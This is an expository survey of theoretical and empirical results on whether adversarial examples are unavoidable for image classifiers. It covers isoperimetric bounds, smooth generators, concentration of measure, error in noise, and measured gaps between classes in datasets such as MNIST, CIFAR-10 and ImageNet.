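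They then assume that the person leaves at least half of all images unlabelled, which is true if no label fits static. The labelled images together make up at most half of all images, so the theorem applies to them as a single class. More than 99% of labelled images at 224 by 224 must therefore lie within an L2 distance of 6.3 of an image the person would not label.

Dai and Gifford conclude that a tiny change can erase the meaning of most meaningful images, and that the meaning must therefore come from something equally tiny. They give line drawings as an example, and show a faint parachute that people can make out over either a photograph or static. The numbers are plausible, since a variant of their bound that counts whole pixels allows about 367 pixels to change in a 224 by 224 image, and a circle 100 pixels across, drawn one pixel thick, takes about 300.

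Dai and Gifford acknowledge that the example works less well in L2. Changing each of the circle's 900 coordinates by 0.5 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 15, more than twice the bound. The line would have to be fainter to fit, with each coordinate changed by about 50 grey levels. Even that change would be too large with unlimited bit depth, and they have no settled account of which small L2 changes carry meaning for people.

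The argument is valid, but it counts every labelled image equally, so the theorem itself implies that nearly all of them are close to being unlabelled. Most are probably something like static with a trace of a shape in it, and every photograph ever taken could be in the remaining 1%. The theorem also shows only that some small change would alter a person's answer, and the change that fools a network is usually a different one. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that matched human vision should be sensitive to the same small changes as people, and that current training methods do not produce such a system.

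### From volume to probability

Shafahi and colleagues allow images to be unevenly distributed. Each class has its own probability density over the cube, and U is the highest value this density reaches, relative to a density that is uniform over the whole cube. The probability that an image of the class falls in some set is then at most U times the volume of that set. Applying this to the safe set gives their theorem. If a classifier assigns a class at most half the cube, the share of that class's images that are both correctly labelled and safe within an L2 budget of ε is at most

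U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it covers perfect classifiers. The fraction after U is a standard upper bound on the bell-curve tail in the isoperimetric argument.

The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. The error comes from an appendix, where the tail estimate is missing a factor of one half. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected formula and call the original a typo. When U is 1, the printed formula would leave 0.03% of images safe at a budget of 1, but the correct figure is 0.7%. The mean-brightness rule is a counterexample to the printed formula. At a budget of 1.5, about 1.0 in ten million points of the cube are safely inside the rule's "bright" region, but the printed formula would allow only 0.8 in ten million.

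U is smallest, at 1, when a class is spread evenly over the entire cube. If the class is spread evenly over only part of the cube, U is 1 divided by the volume of that part. The table gives the budget at which at most 1% of a class is safe, according to the theorem.

| How the class is spread | U | L2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole cube | 1 | 0.95 |
| Evenly over half of it | 2 | 1.04 |
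| Evenly over a thousandth of it | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 3,072 independent coordinates, each using 99% of its range | 2.6 × 10^13 | 3.2 |
| 3,072 independent coordinates, each using 90% of its range | 4 × 10^140 | 10.2 |

U enters the budget only through its logarithm, so making a class a thousand times denser raises the budget by less than 1. But U can grow exponentially with d, as the last two rows show. Removing a tenth of each coordinate's range hardly changes how an image looks, yet it raises the budget to 10.2, about twenty times the usual one. With 150,528 coordinates, it raises the budget to 71. Shafahi and colleagues therefore argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the data's distribution rather than its dimension.

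For a given U, the guarantee appears suddenly as the budget grows. In the last row, it covers none of the class up to a budget of about 10.1, but 99% of it by 10.2.

They also prove a bound for attacks that change a limited number of coordinates by any amount. When U is 1, changing 128 coordinates of a CIFAR-sized image is enough to cause misclassification for 99% of the class, similar to Dai and Gifford's 92. Another theorem guarantees only that a class contains at least one vulnerable image, but it applies to classes with far less volume. At a budget of √d, it covers any class that fills a box with sides of 0.043. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the perturbation need not be small. A budget of √d is enough to replace any image with any other.

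### Why the L-infinity version is weak

A perturbation's L-infinity norm is never larger than its L2 norm, so the theorem holds in L-infinity with the same formula. But the values of ε that matter in L-infinity are far below 1. At 8/255, even when U is 1, the formula's upper bound on the safe share is about 500%, which rules nothing out. Dai and Gifford's bounds have the same problem, because for norms that put more weight on the largest change, their limit on ε approaches 1, the full range of a coordinate.

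A better proof would not help much, because no theorem about every classifier on the cube can guarantee adversarial examples for more than about 6% of random images at a budget of 8/255. Suppose a classifier looks only at the red value of the top left pixel and outputs one label if it is below one half and another if it is above. An attacker can change the label only when that value is within 8/255 of one half, which is true of about 6% of random images. The inequality that Shafahi and colleagues derive, before they simplify it, limits the safe part of a region filling half the cube to 46.9% of the cube, and the safe part under the single-pixel rule is also 46.9%. They report that such near-matches exist and conclude that the theorem is close to the best possible in L-infinity.

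The unsimplified inequality is more useful for small regions. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, at least one region fills no more than a thousandth of the cube. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can reach at least 12% of that region's volume, and with a budget of 0.1, at least about 58%. These are still fractions of volume, and converting them to probabilities again requires U.

### Possible escapes

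Shafahi and colleagues consider several ways a classifier might avoid their theorems. The most important is a very large U. Real images may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the cube, in which case their volume is zero and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can give the surface volume by adding a little random noise to every pixel, and then look for adversarial examples of the noisy images.

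This reply is correct in principle but makes little difference with actual numbers. Adding uniform noise of up to 8/255 in either direction to each coordinate of a single CIFAR-sized image produces a cloud of noisy images with a U of about 16^3072. For that U, the theorem requires a budget of 52, while the cube's opposite corners are only 55 apart. Using a million images instead of one divides U by at most a million, which hardly changes the required budget.

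Another possible way around the theorem is to let the classifier answer "don't know". It could give object labels to a small part of the cube and refuse everything else. The theorem still applies if "don't know" counts as a label, because the cat region fills less than half the cube and most of its volume is near the edge. An attacker can then push cat images into "don't know", which Shafahi and colleagues note would make the classifier less useful. But the theorem no longer guarantees that the attacker can turn a cat into a dog. That is a considerable improvement for someone running an upload filter, who can send rejected pictures to a human reviewer.

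Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be converted into a classifier about as robust at distance ε/2, so robust detection at ε is possible only if about equally robust classification at ε/2 is. Suppose the detector accepts a clean image with the right label, and rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of it. Given a perturbed image no more than ε/2 from the clean one, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of the perturbed image for any image the detector accepts, and outputs its label. The search succeeds because the clean image is in range, and any image it finds is within ε of the clean one, so the label is right.

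The search would take far too long to run, but the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues and of Dai and Gifford cover slow classifiers as well as fast ones. Letting a classifier refuse to answer can therefore at most double the distance at which the theorems apply. If U is 1 and no classifier can keep more than 0.7% of a class safe at a budget of 1, no detector can do so at a budget of 2. Tramèr also used the result to check 14 published detectors. The claimed performance of 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which makes those claims hard to believe.

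Shafahi and colleagues also suggest "feature squeezing", which means reducing an image to fewer dimensions before classifying it. For example, averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks a 224 by 224 image to 32 by 32 and cuts the L2 norm of any perturbation by at least a factor of seven. A classifier that withstands perturbations of norm 0.5 on the small images therefore withstands 3.5 on the large ones. Squeezing works for photographs because people can often still recognise them after shrinking. But most images in the cube look like static, which averages out to nearly uniform grey, so shrinking them could remove most of the differences between classes along with the perturbation.

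The remaining suggestion is that adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute. This would protect users without contradicting the theorems, which only establish that such examples exist. Dai and Gifford also leave open the possibility that their results do not carry over to the soft scores a model computes before assigning a label.

### Static and photographs

Dai and Gifford's result on its own implies nothing about photographs, because almost every point in the cube is static. For example, a classifier could take a collection of CIFAR-10-size cat photographs and label everything within an L2 distance of 4 of any of them as "cat". Every photograph in the collection is then safe at any budget below 4, even though Dai and Gifford's bound is 3.7.

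This does not contradict the theorem, because nearly all the points in the cat region are in a thin layer at the edge. In 3,072 dimensions, only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of a ball's volume lie closer to the centre than 99% of the radius. The photographs, at the centres of the balls, are among the rare exceptions the theorem allows. Whether the same construction would work for cats and dogs at once depends on how far apart the two sets of photographs are, which the theorem does not determine.

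Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers photographs, but its guarantee weakens as U grows. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, it no longer rules out a robust accuracy of 99% on a class once U reaches 7, which happens if the coordinates are independent and each uses 99.94% of its range. For a budget of 3 on 224 by 224 images, U has to reach about 3.5 × 10^13, which happens if each independent coordinate uses 99.98% of its range. Photographs differ from static by much more than this. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put their estimates for real image classes into the formula, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images fell below zero.

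Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. They still suspect that for complex classes the limits are much worse than people expect.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, the data must be localized, meaning that most of their probability lies in a region of very small volume. How small depends on the budget and the classifier, and a classifier that gives every image the same label implies very little. The paper treats human vision as a robust classifier for natural images and infers that the images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet may be localized, which would explain why the impossibility theorems do not rule out robust classifiers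 for them. Localization is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since two classes can each occupy a tiny part of the cube and still lie side by side.

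## Theorems that start from a data generator or from a classifier's errors

Shafahi and colleagues' density-bound theorem guarantees little for photographs, because photographs occupy so little of the cube. Other theorems don't depend on volume in the cube. Some assume that a smooth function produces the images from random numbers. Others assume that a classifier already makes a few errors, and bound how far the remaining inputs can be from those errors. All of them use the isoperimetric argument, but they apply it to different spaces, and whether a perfect classifier is exempt depends on the space.

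### Images from a smooth generator

An image generator is a function that turns a list of k random numbers, called latent variables, into a picture. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that such a function produces all natural images and that its latent variables are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1. Usually k is far smaller than d. Their generators turn 100 latent variables into images with thousands of coordinates.

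These theorems also assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version of this assumption, moving the latent variables by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t, where L is a constant.

Any image classifier also labels the latent space, since each latent vector takes the label of the image it generates. If no label covers more than half of the probability, the isoperimetric argument shows that at least a fraction 2Φ(t) − 1 of latent vectors lie within t of one with a different label, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For t = 2, this fraction is 95%. The generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, so at least 95% of generated images have an adversarial example within 2L for any such classifier. The paper's simplified formula gives 83%.

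More images are vulnerable when there are more classes. A latent step of 1 can change the label of 68% of images if there are two equal classes, and of 89% if there are ten.

Whether 2L is small depends on the typical norm of an image. A latent vector typically has norm √k. If the generator is scaled so that images have the same typical norm, a perturbation of 2L is a fraction 2L/√k of an image's norm. With L = 1, this is 20% for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The fraction does not depend on the number of pixels. A large number of latent variables, combined with a generator that stays smooth, makes every classifier vulnerable.

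The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it applies even to perfect classifiers and to people. It also extends to two classifiers that disagree on 5% of generated images. If no class is too large, then for at least 73% of generated images, the same perturbation of norm at most 2L changes both classifiers' labels. This would explain why one altered image often fools several networks.

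Fawzi and colleagues contrast flat boundaries in the latent space, which come closest to the limit on robustness, with a chequerboard of small regions. With 100 latent variables, a step of 0.05 is enough to change the label for only 4% of latent vectors if a flat boundary runs through the middle of the space, but for more than 99% if the space is divided into a chequerboard of unit cells.

### Perturbations on and off the generated set

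In the proof, the perturbed picture is one that the generator could have produced, but an attacker can add any pattern of pixel changes. The nearest differently labelled point of any kind is at least as close as the nearest differently labelled generated image, so the proof's upper limit on the distance holds for both.

Fawzi and colleagues show that a direct proof for unrestricted perturbations could give a limit lower by a factor of two at most. They modify an arbitrary classifier so that it first replaces its input with the nearest generated image, then labels that image. If an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance r, to x′, the generated image nearest to x′ is at most r from x′, because x itself is that close, and so at most 2r from x. The attacker can therefore change the label only if r is at least half the distance from x to the nearest generated image with a different label.

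They computed the limit for two small generators, one trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers, enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels) and one on CIFAR-10. The table gives the L2 distance within which a quarter of images change label, as a fraction of the typical image norm. In the last row, adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack has perturbed.

| | Limit for any classifier | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any perturbation |
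|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, three standard networks | 0.36 | 0.031 to 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, two standard networks | 0.10 | 0.005 to 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained network | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

A tenth of the norm is a large perturbation. If a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28, as in the earlier conversion, the limit is about 2.8, more than five times the standard L2 budget of 0.5. The theorem's limit is therefore far above the robustness that networks achieve. Most of this gap seems to come from the smoothness step. In the latent space, where smoothness is not involved, the limit is only about two to six times the distances for the trained networks.

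The smoothness estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. For each of 100 random latent lists, Fawzi and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the nearby list that changed the picture most. This search can miss the largest change. If it did, the generator is less smooth than estimated, and the true limit is higher than the one in the table.

### If photographs have no such generator

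These numbers describe generated images. To extend them to photographs, Fawzi and colleagues add a correction δ, the average distance one would have to move generated images to make their distribution match the real one. With ten equal classes, the average distance from a photograph to a change of label is then at most 0.47L + δ. This bound is useful if δ is small. If the generated images lie several units from any photograph in L2, the bound proves nothing about a budget of 0.5, even if the images look convincing.

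A more basic difficulty is that the latent space is connected. A continuous generator that produces both cats and trucks must also produce a gradual series of images between them, and any classifier must change its answer somewhere in that series. If a gap separates real cats from real trucks, the generator must either fill it with images nobody could photograph or jump across it. The theorem permits jumps, and Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a generator with a separate function for each class, which need not be smooth between classes. But the theorem's limit on robustness then cannot fall below the size of the jump. For classes 4 apart in L2, it would not guarantee that adversarial examples exist at budgets below 4.

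The argument also works in reverse. If people withstand small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of latent variables, because people would then be vulnerable too. With k = 100 latent variables, the theorem's limits on robustness are large enough that there is no contradiction. On this reading, the theorem restricts which generators could faithfully model natural images and leaves open whether robust classifiers exist.

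Fewer latent variables seem to allow more robustness. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) fits simple generative models to handwritten zeros and sixes and attacks the best possible classifier for each model. For the paper's example digit, the L2 perturbation needed to cause an error fell from 22.6 with 1 latent dimension to 11 with 10 dimensions and 7 with 100.

### Two concentric spheres

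*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task for which a robust classifier is known to exist. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Points from different classes are always at least 0.3 apart. A rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 changes its answer.

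They trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so its true class stayed the same. The attack still found errors. The nearest error it found was 0.18 away, on average, from a point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

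The 0.18 can be larger than the 0.15 that the perfect rule guarantees because the two numbers measure distances to different kinds of points. The perfect rule's answer changes at a distance of 0.15, on a point between the spheres that belongs to neither class. The network's errors are on the inner sphere itself, where the perfect rule makes none.

The network is fragile because it has some errors left, however few. The isoperimetric inequality on the sphere shows how much damage they do. Of all error sets with a given share of the surface, the one that is furthest from everything else on average is a round cap. Since nearly all of the sphere lies close to its equator, a cap that holds 1% of the surface begins only 2.33/√d above it, and a typical point is about that far from the cap. In general, if a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the sphere, the average distance to an error is at most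 about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Largest average distance to an error, d = 500 | The same, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.056 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.086 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.108 |

Reducing the error rate therefore increases the distance to errors, but very slowly. Cutting the rate from one in 100 to one in a million only doubles the distance. For an average distance of 0.3, the width of the gap between the spheres, a classifier would need an error rate of about 10^−11 in 500 dimensions and about 10^−62 in 3,072.

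Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, using anywhere from 1,000 training points to an unlimited supply, and measured them at several stages of training. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the largest that the formula allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did about as well as a much simpler one. In this task, at least, rearranging the errors could hardly have made the networks more robust.

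The simple network shows where such rare errors come from. It computes a weighted sum of the squares of a point's coordinates, after a rotation, and answers "outer" if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 weights are between 0.59 and 1. Trained on fresh data throughout, it learned such weights and had no adversarial examples. Trained on a fixed set of one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its weights were out of range (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). A random point has about equal amounts in every direction, so the effects of weights that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can make the network misclassify an inner point by shifting it towards directions whose weights are too large until the sum exceeds 1.

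Training also did not reliably preserve a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from weights that were all in range, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps. The network's average loss on test points fell at the same time, because greater confidence on typical points lowers the average and the worst points barely affect it.

So the vulnerability in this task is avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses distances between training points, and argues that with a modest sample it classifies both clean and perturbed inputs almost perfectly. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere are nearly always about √2 times its radius apart. That distance is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one, a difference that is easy to detect.

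### Errors under concentration of measure

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to every distribution with concentration of measure. The two-step proof assumes that if a set holds at least half of the probability, expanding it by a distance b leaves out at most a share α(b). It also assumes that the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b).

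1. Expand the error region by b. If the result held no more than half of the probability, the inputs outside it would hold at least half. Expanding those inputs by b would then leave out at most α(b), which is less than the error region holds, so some of them would be within b of an error. But they are by definition the inputs that are not.
2. The expanded error region therefore holds more than half. Expanding it again, by b₂, leaves out at most α(b₂).

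Nearly every input therefore lies within b + b₂ of an error. The same proof works for any set of undesirable inputs that is not too rare, whatever the set's shape and even if the inputs are not errors.

A simple case is images whose coordinates are independent, each with any distribution. If an attacker may change b of the d coordinates by any amount, the share of images the attacker cannot turn into errors is at most exp(−b²/d) divided by the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, an attacker can therefore make it wrong on 99% of CIFAR-sized images by changing 168 coordinates, or 5.5% of them. At 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 1,178 changes, or 0.8%. With an error rate of one in a million, the numbers rise only to 238 and 1,665. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that for distributions of this kind, an attacker can find such errors in a practical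 amount of time.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list the high-dimensional sphere, cube and Gaussian among the concentrated families, and remark that natural examples seem more likely to be concentrated than not. They leave open whether real images are concentrated. In the families they list, the conclusion holds unless the error rate shrinks exponentially with d.

A perfect classifier has no error region, so it escapes this theorem, though not the generator theorem.

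The theorem also has to be applied to the right distribution. The two spheres taken together are not concentrated, since the inner sphere holds half of the probability and expanding it by 0.2 does not reach any point of the outer one. Each sphere on its own is highly concentrated, which is why Gilmer and colleagues work with one at a time. If the whole collection of photographs were concentrated at a distance well below the usual budgets, two equal classes could not be far apart, because one class would hold half of the probability and most of the other would have to lie close to it. If only the individual classes are concentrated, they can be far apart and a robust classifier can exist, but any imperfect classifier will have errors close to most images in the classes where it errs. A large measured gap between classes is therefore evidence against the generator theorem's assumptions, but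 not against the error-region theorems.

Real classes may not be concentrated to this degree either. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues found a flat boundary that separates 1% of the images from the rest at an average L2 distance of 6.59, so no theorem that covers every error region of that size can guarantee a shorter average distance. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. An adversarially trained network had an estimated average distance of 5.0, even though its error rate was twice as high, at 1.4%.

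### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, do not need to know the distribution of photographs. They add random noise to many copies of one photograph and study the noisy copies, whose distribution they know exactly because they chose it.

Let the noise in each coordinate have a standard deviation of σ, and suppose first that the classifier is linear, so its boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across, and that part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ. If the classifier errs on a share μ of the copies, the boundary must be

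−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean image. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. The whole noise vector is much longer, since it has a norm of about σ√d, which is 5.5 at CIFAR-10 size. An error rate of 1% in noise of that length thus implies an error about 24 times closer. At 224 by 224 pixels the noise has a norm of 39, the error is still at 0.23, and the ratio is about 167.

Part of the result also holds for networks, whose boundaries are not flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier of any kind gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all copies lie within 2.33 standard deviations of an error, a distance of 0.23 here.

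This applies to the noisy copies, and the clean image may be much farther from any error. Suppose a classifier errs only on points more than 5.71 from the clean image. It misclassifies about 1% of the copies, and half of the copies are within 0.17 of an error. The theorem does not rule out such a classifier, so experiments are needed to determine whether clean photographs have nearby errors.

Ford and colleagues compared the two distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. Most of the results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. One network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies (σ = 0.08) of an ImageNet panda photograph as miniature poodles. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at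 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so a prediction based on one wrong label can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than one would expect from the error rates in noise. The remaining question is why networks make those errors. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes each coordinate by about 25 grey levels, which a person sees easily but can usually ignore. Training on noisy images helps only partly. With σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images after training, but only 77.5% of new ones.

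The formula also implies that the classifier can get no more than about 3 in 10 million noisy copies with σ = 0.1 wrong if half of them are to be at least 0.5, a standard budget, from an error. The error rates measured here are far higher, though the geometry does not rule out a rate this low. There is at least one exception to the parallel between noise and attacks. An adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations without doing better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is not even roughly flat.

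### Attacks that leave the true label alone

A classifier can make an error near a clean image either because it responds to something irrelevant or because the perturbation moved the image towards a true class boundary that the classifier slightly misplaces. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates these two causes in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

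The true label depends on which side of a flat surface an input lies, and a trained linear classifier uses another flat surface, tilted from the first by an angle θ. An attack is called consistent if it changes the classifier's answer without changing the true score, whose sign gives the true label. Such an attack must move parallel to the true surface, so it can use only the component of the classifier's weights that is perpendicular to the true weights. The L2 norm of that component is sin θ times the norm of the full weights, so a consistent attack needs 1/sin θ times the L2 budget of an unrestricted one.

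If the input coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the error rate on clean inputs is θ divided by 180 degrees. The next table gives an example with d = 3,072, input norms of about 1 and an L2 budget of 0.05. In every row, an unrestricted attack can change the answer on 99% of inputs.

| Error rate on clean inputs | Angle θ | Budget needed, relative to an unrestricted attack | Inputs with a consistent attack |
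|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 60° | 1.2 times | 98% |
| 10% | 18° | 3.2 times | 61% |
| 1% | 1.8° | 32 times | 7% |
| 0 | 0° | no budget is enough | 0 |

By this measure, lower error does give real protection, which seems to conflict with the results for spheres and noise. They differ because the measure requires an attack to keep the true score fixed, which is stricter than keeping the true label. An attacker who only has to keep the label can also move an input towards the true surface and stop just short of it. The tilted classifier's errors fill two thin wedges between the true surface and its own, and these wedges run through the whole space. With an error rate of 1%, about 99% of inputs are within 0.05 of a misclassified point with the same true label. Vilucchio and colleagues note that their measure gives only a lower limit on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and in this example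 that limit is very low.

Both numbers are informative. The many errors in the wedges lie almost on the true surface, where the correct class is about to change, as with a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5. The panda that a network misclassifies as a poodle instead resembles the 7%, where the perturbation doesn't affect the true class. An error-region theorem counts both kinds of error, so it can make an accurate classifier look worse than it is.

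More data does not eliminate consistent attacks in this model if the number of training examples grows only in proportion to d. Even the best possible method leaves some angle between the two surfaces, although its error rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples per dimension. More examples reduced errors under consistent attacks faster than those under unrestricted attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues call the remaining vulnerability irreducible under their assumptions, which include true weights that can take any value. If most of the true weights are zero, or can take only a few values, a learner with enough examples may recover the true rule exactly, and then no consistent attack exists.

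## How far apart the classes of real datasets are

The theorems allow a robust classifier if the classes of real photographs lie far enough apart. Researchers can check this by measuring the distances between differently labelled images in a dataset. In the standard research datasets, apart from a few labelling mistakes, no two such images are close enough for the usual norm budgets to make their labels conflict. It is much less clear what this implies about images that nobody has collected.

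### Measured gaps in L-infinity

Yang and colleagues exhaustively searched four datasets for the nearest training image with a different label to each training image and each test image. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones. The last column of the table divides half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images by the budget, so a value above 1 means that the perturbations allowed around any two such images never overlap.

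| | Budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Two of the datasets needed cleaning first. Yang and colleagues dropped three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN because one picture appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another very close pair included a clearly wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three pictures that appeared under both the cat and dog labels, along with two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes would be zero. The cleaning seems fair, because no classifier can label both copies of a duplicate correctly even without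 an attack, and a handful of images among tens of thousands hardly affects robust accuracy.

However, separation is easy to achieve in the L-infinity norm. A distance of 0.212 means only that at least one of the 3,072 coordinates differs by 54 grey levels, and two unrelated photographs can be expected to differ that much somewhere.

### Why separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist

Suppose the classes are r-separated, meaning that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Define a classifier that outputs the class with the member closest to its input. Now let an attacker move a cat image x to a point x′ at most r away.

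1. The distance from x′ to the nearest cat is at most r, because x is itself a cat.
2. Every dog is at least 2r from x, so it is at least 2r − r = r from x′.

So no other class is closer to x′ than the cats are, and the classifier still outputs "cat". A tie is possible only if the attacker uses all of r. The classifier is also right on every clean image, where the distance to the correct class is zero. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for any norm, any number of classes and any d.

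Yang and colleagues prove slightly more than this. They divide each distance by r and use the results as class scores, which change by at most t/r when the image moves by a distance t. A function whose rate of change is limited in this way is called Lipschitz. A robust classifier therefore does not need a score function so irregular that no network could approximate it.

They also checked whether ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, by training them on the test images as well. At the budgets in the table, these networks withstood attacks on 99.98% of MNIST images, 99.90% of SVHN images and 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images. This is no evidence that a network can learn to be robust on images it has never seen. The best CIFAR-10 network trained without the test images in the same paper withstood attacks on about 52% of them.

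### The same gaps in L2

Most of the impossibility theorems concern L2 distance. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports the corresponding L2 distances for real datasets. The closest two training images with different labels are 2.40 apart in MNIST and 2.83 apart in CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over all coordinates, these distances are changes of 22 and 13 grey levels per coordinate. Across the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two classes ranges from 2.83 to 7.0 and averages 5.1.

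By the argument above, some classifier correctly labels every CIFAR-10 training image under any L2 perturbation of size up to 1.41, almost three times the standard budget of 0.5. This is consistent with the generator theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, whose limit for a CIFAR-10 generator is about 2.8. But 1.41 is less than 1.74, the L2 norm of the largest perturbation allowed by an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could therefore move the closest pair of images to the same point, while an attacker limited to 8/255 per coordinate could not.

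### Counting the errors that nobody can avoid

The smallest distance between classes in a dataset depends on a single pair of images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) instead uses all the distances to calculate the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on a given two-class dataset under attack.

If a cat image and a dog image are at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within the budget ε of both. A classifier has to give that point a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two images. Such a pair is called a conflict. The number of errors that conflicts force is the size of a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. Each pair in the matching forces at least one error, and the errors add up because the pairs share no images. The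 conflicts force no further errors, because the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory shows that every conflict can be broken by giving up exactly as many images as there are pairs in the matching.

For example, take ten images that differ in only one coordinate, so that each is a point on a line. (The scale is arbitrary.)

- Cats: 0, 1, 2, 10, 20
- Dogs: 3, 11, 12, 16, 30

With a budget of 1, a cat and a dog conflict if they are at most 2 apart. There are four conflicts: the dog at 3 conflicts with the cats at 1 and 2, and the cat at 10 conflicts with the dogs at 11 and 12. The largest matching has two pairs, such as 2 with 3 and 10 with 11, so at least two errors are unavoidable. A classifier that outputs "cat" below 6, "dog" from 6 to 18, "cat" from 18 to 25 and "dog" beyond that misclassifies only the dog at 3 and the cat at 10. It is right on the other eight images under every allowed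 perturbation, so the best possible robust accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 2 there are six conflicts and three unavoidable errors. Below a budget of 0.5 there are no conflicts, so no errors are unavoidable.

The example also shows a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The classifier with 80% robust accuracy gets two of the ten images wrong even without an attack. Another classifier could get all ten clean images right, but it would fail on at least four of them under attack at a budget of 1. This trade-off can arise only where there are conflicts. If a dataset has none at a given budget, a single classifier can get all of its images right, both clean and under attack, though this doesn't guarantee the same for other images.

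Bhagoji and colleagues state the result in terms of optimal transport, which here means matching cat images to dog images so that the largest possible share of pairs conflict. The lowest possible error rate is half that share. In this form the result also covers continuous distributions, where there are infinitely many images to match. Unlike the error-region theorems, it does not assume that the classifier already makes mistakes.

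They computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of several datasets, using 2,000 training images from each class. Under the L-infinity norm, the bound for MNIST was zero at nearly every budget they tried and jumped to 50% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, it stayed at zero until the budget passed 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. For a full dataset, the bound rises above zero when the budget reaches half the smallest distance between differently labelled images. Yang et al. and Park et al. measured this distance.

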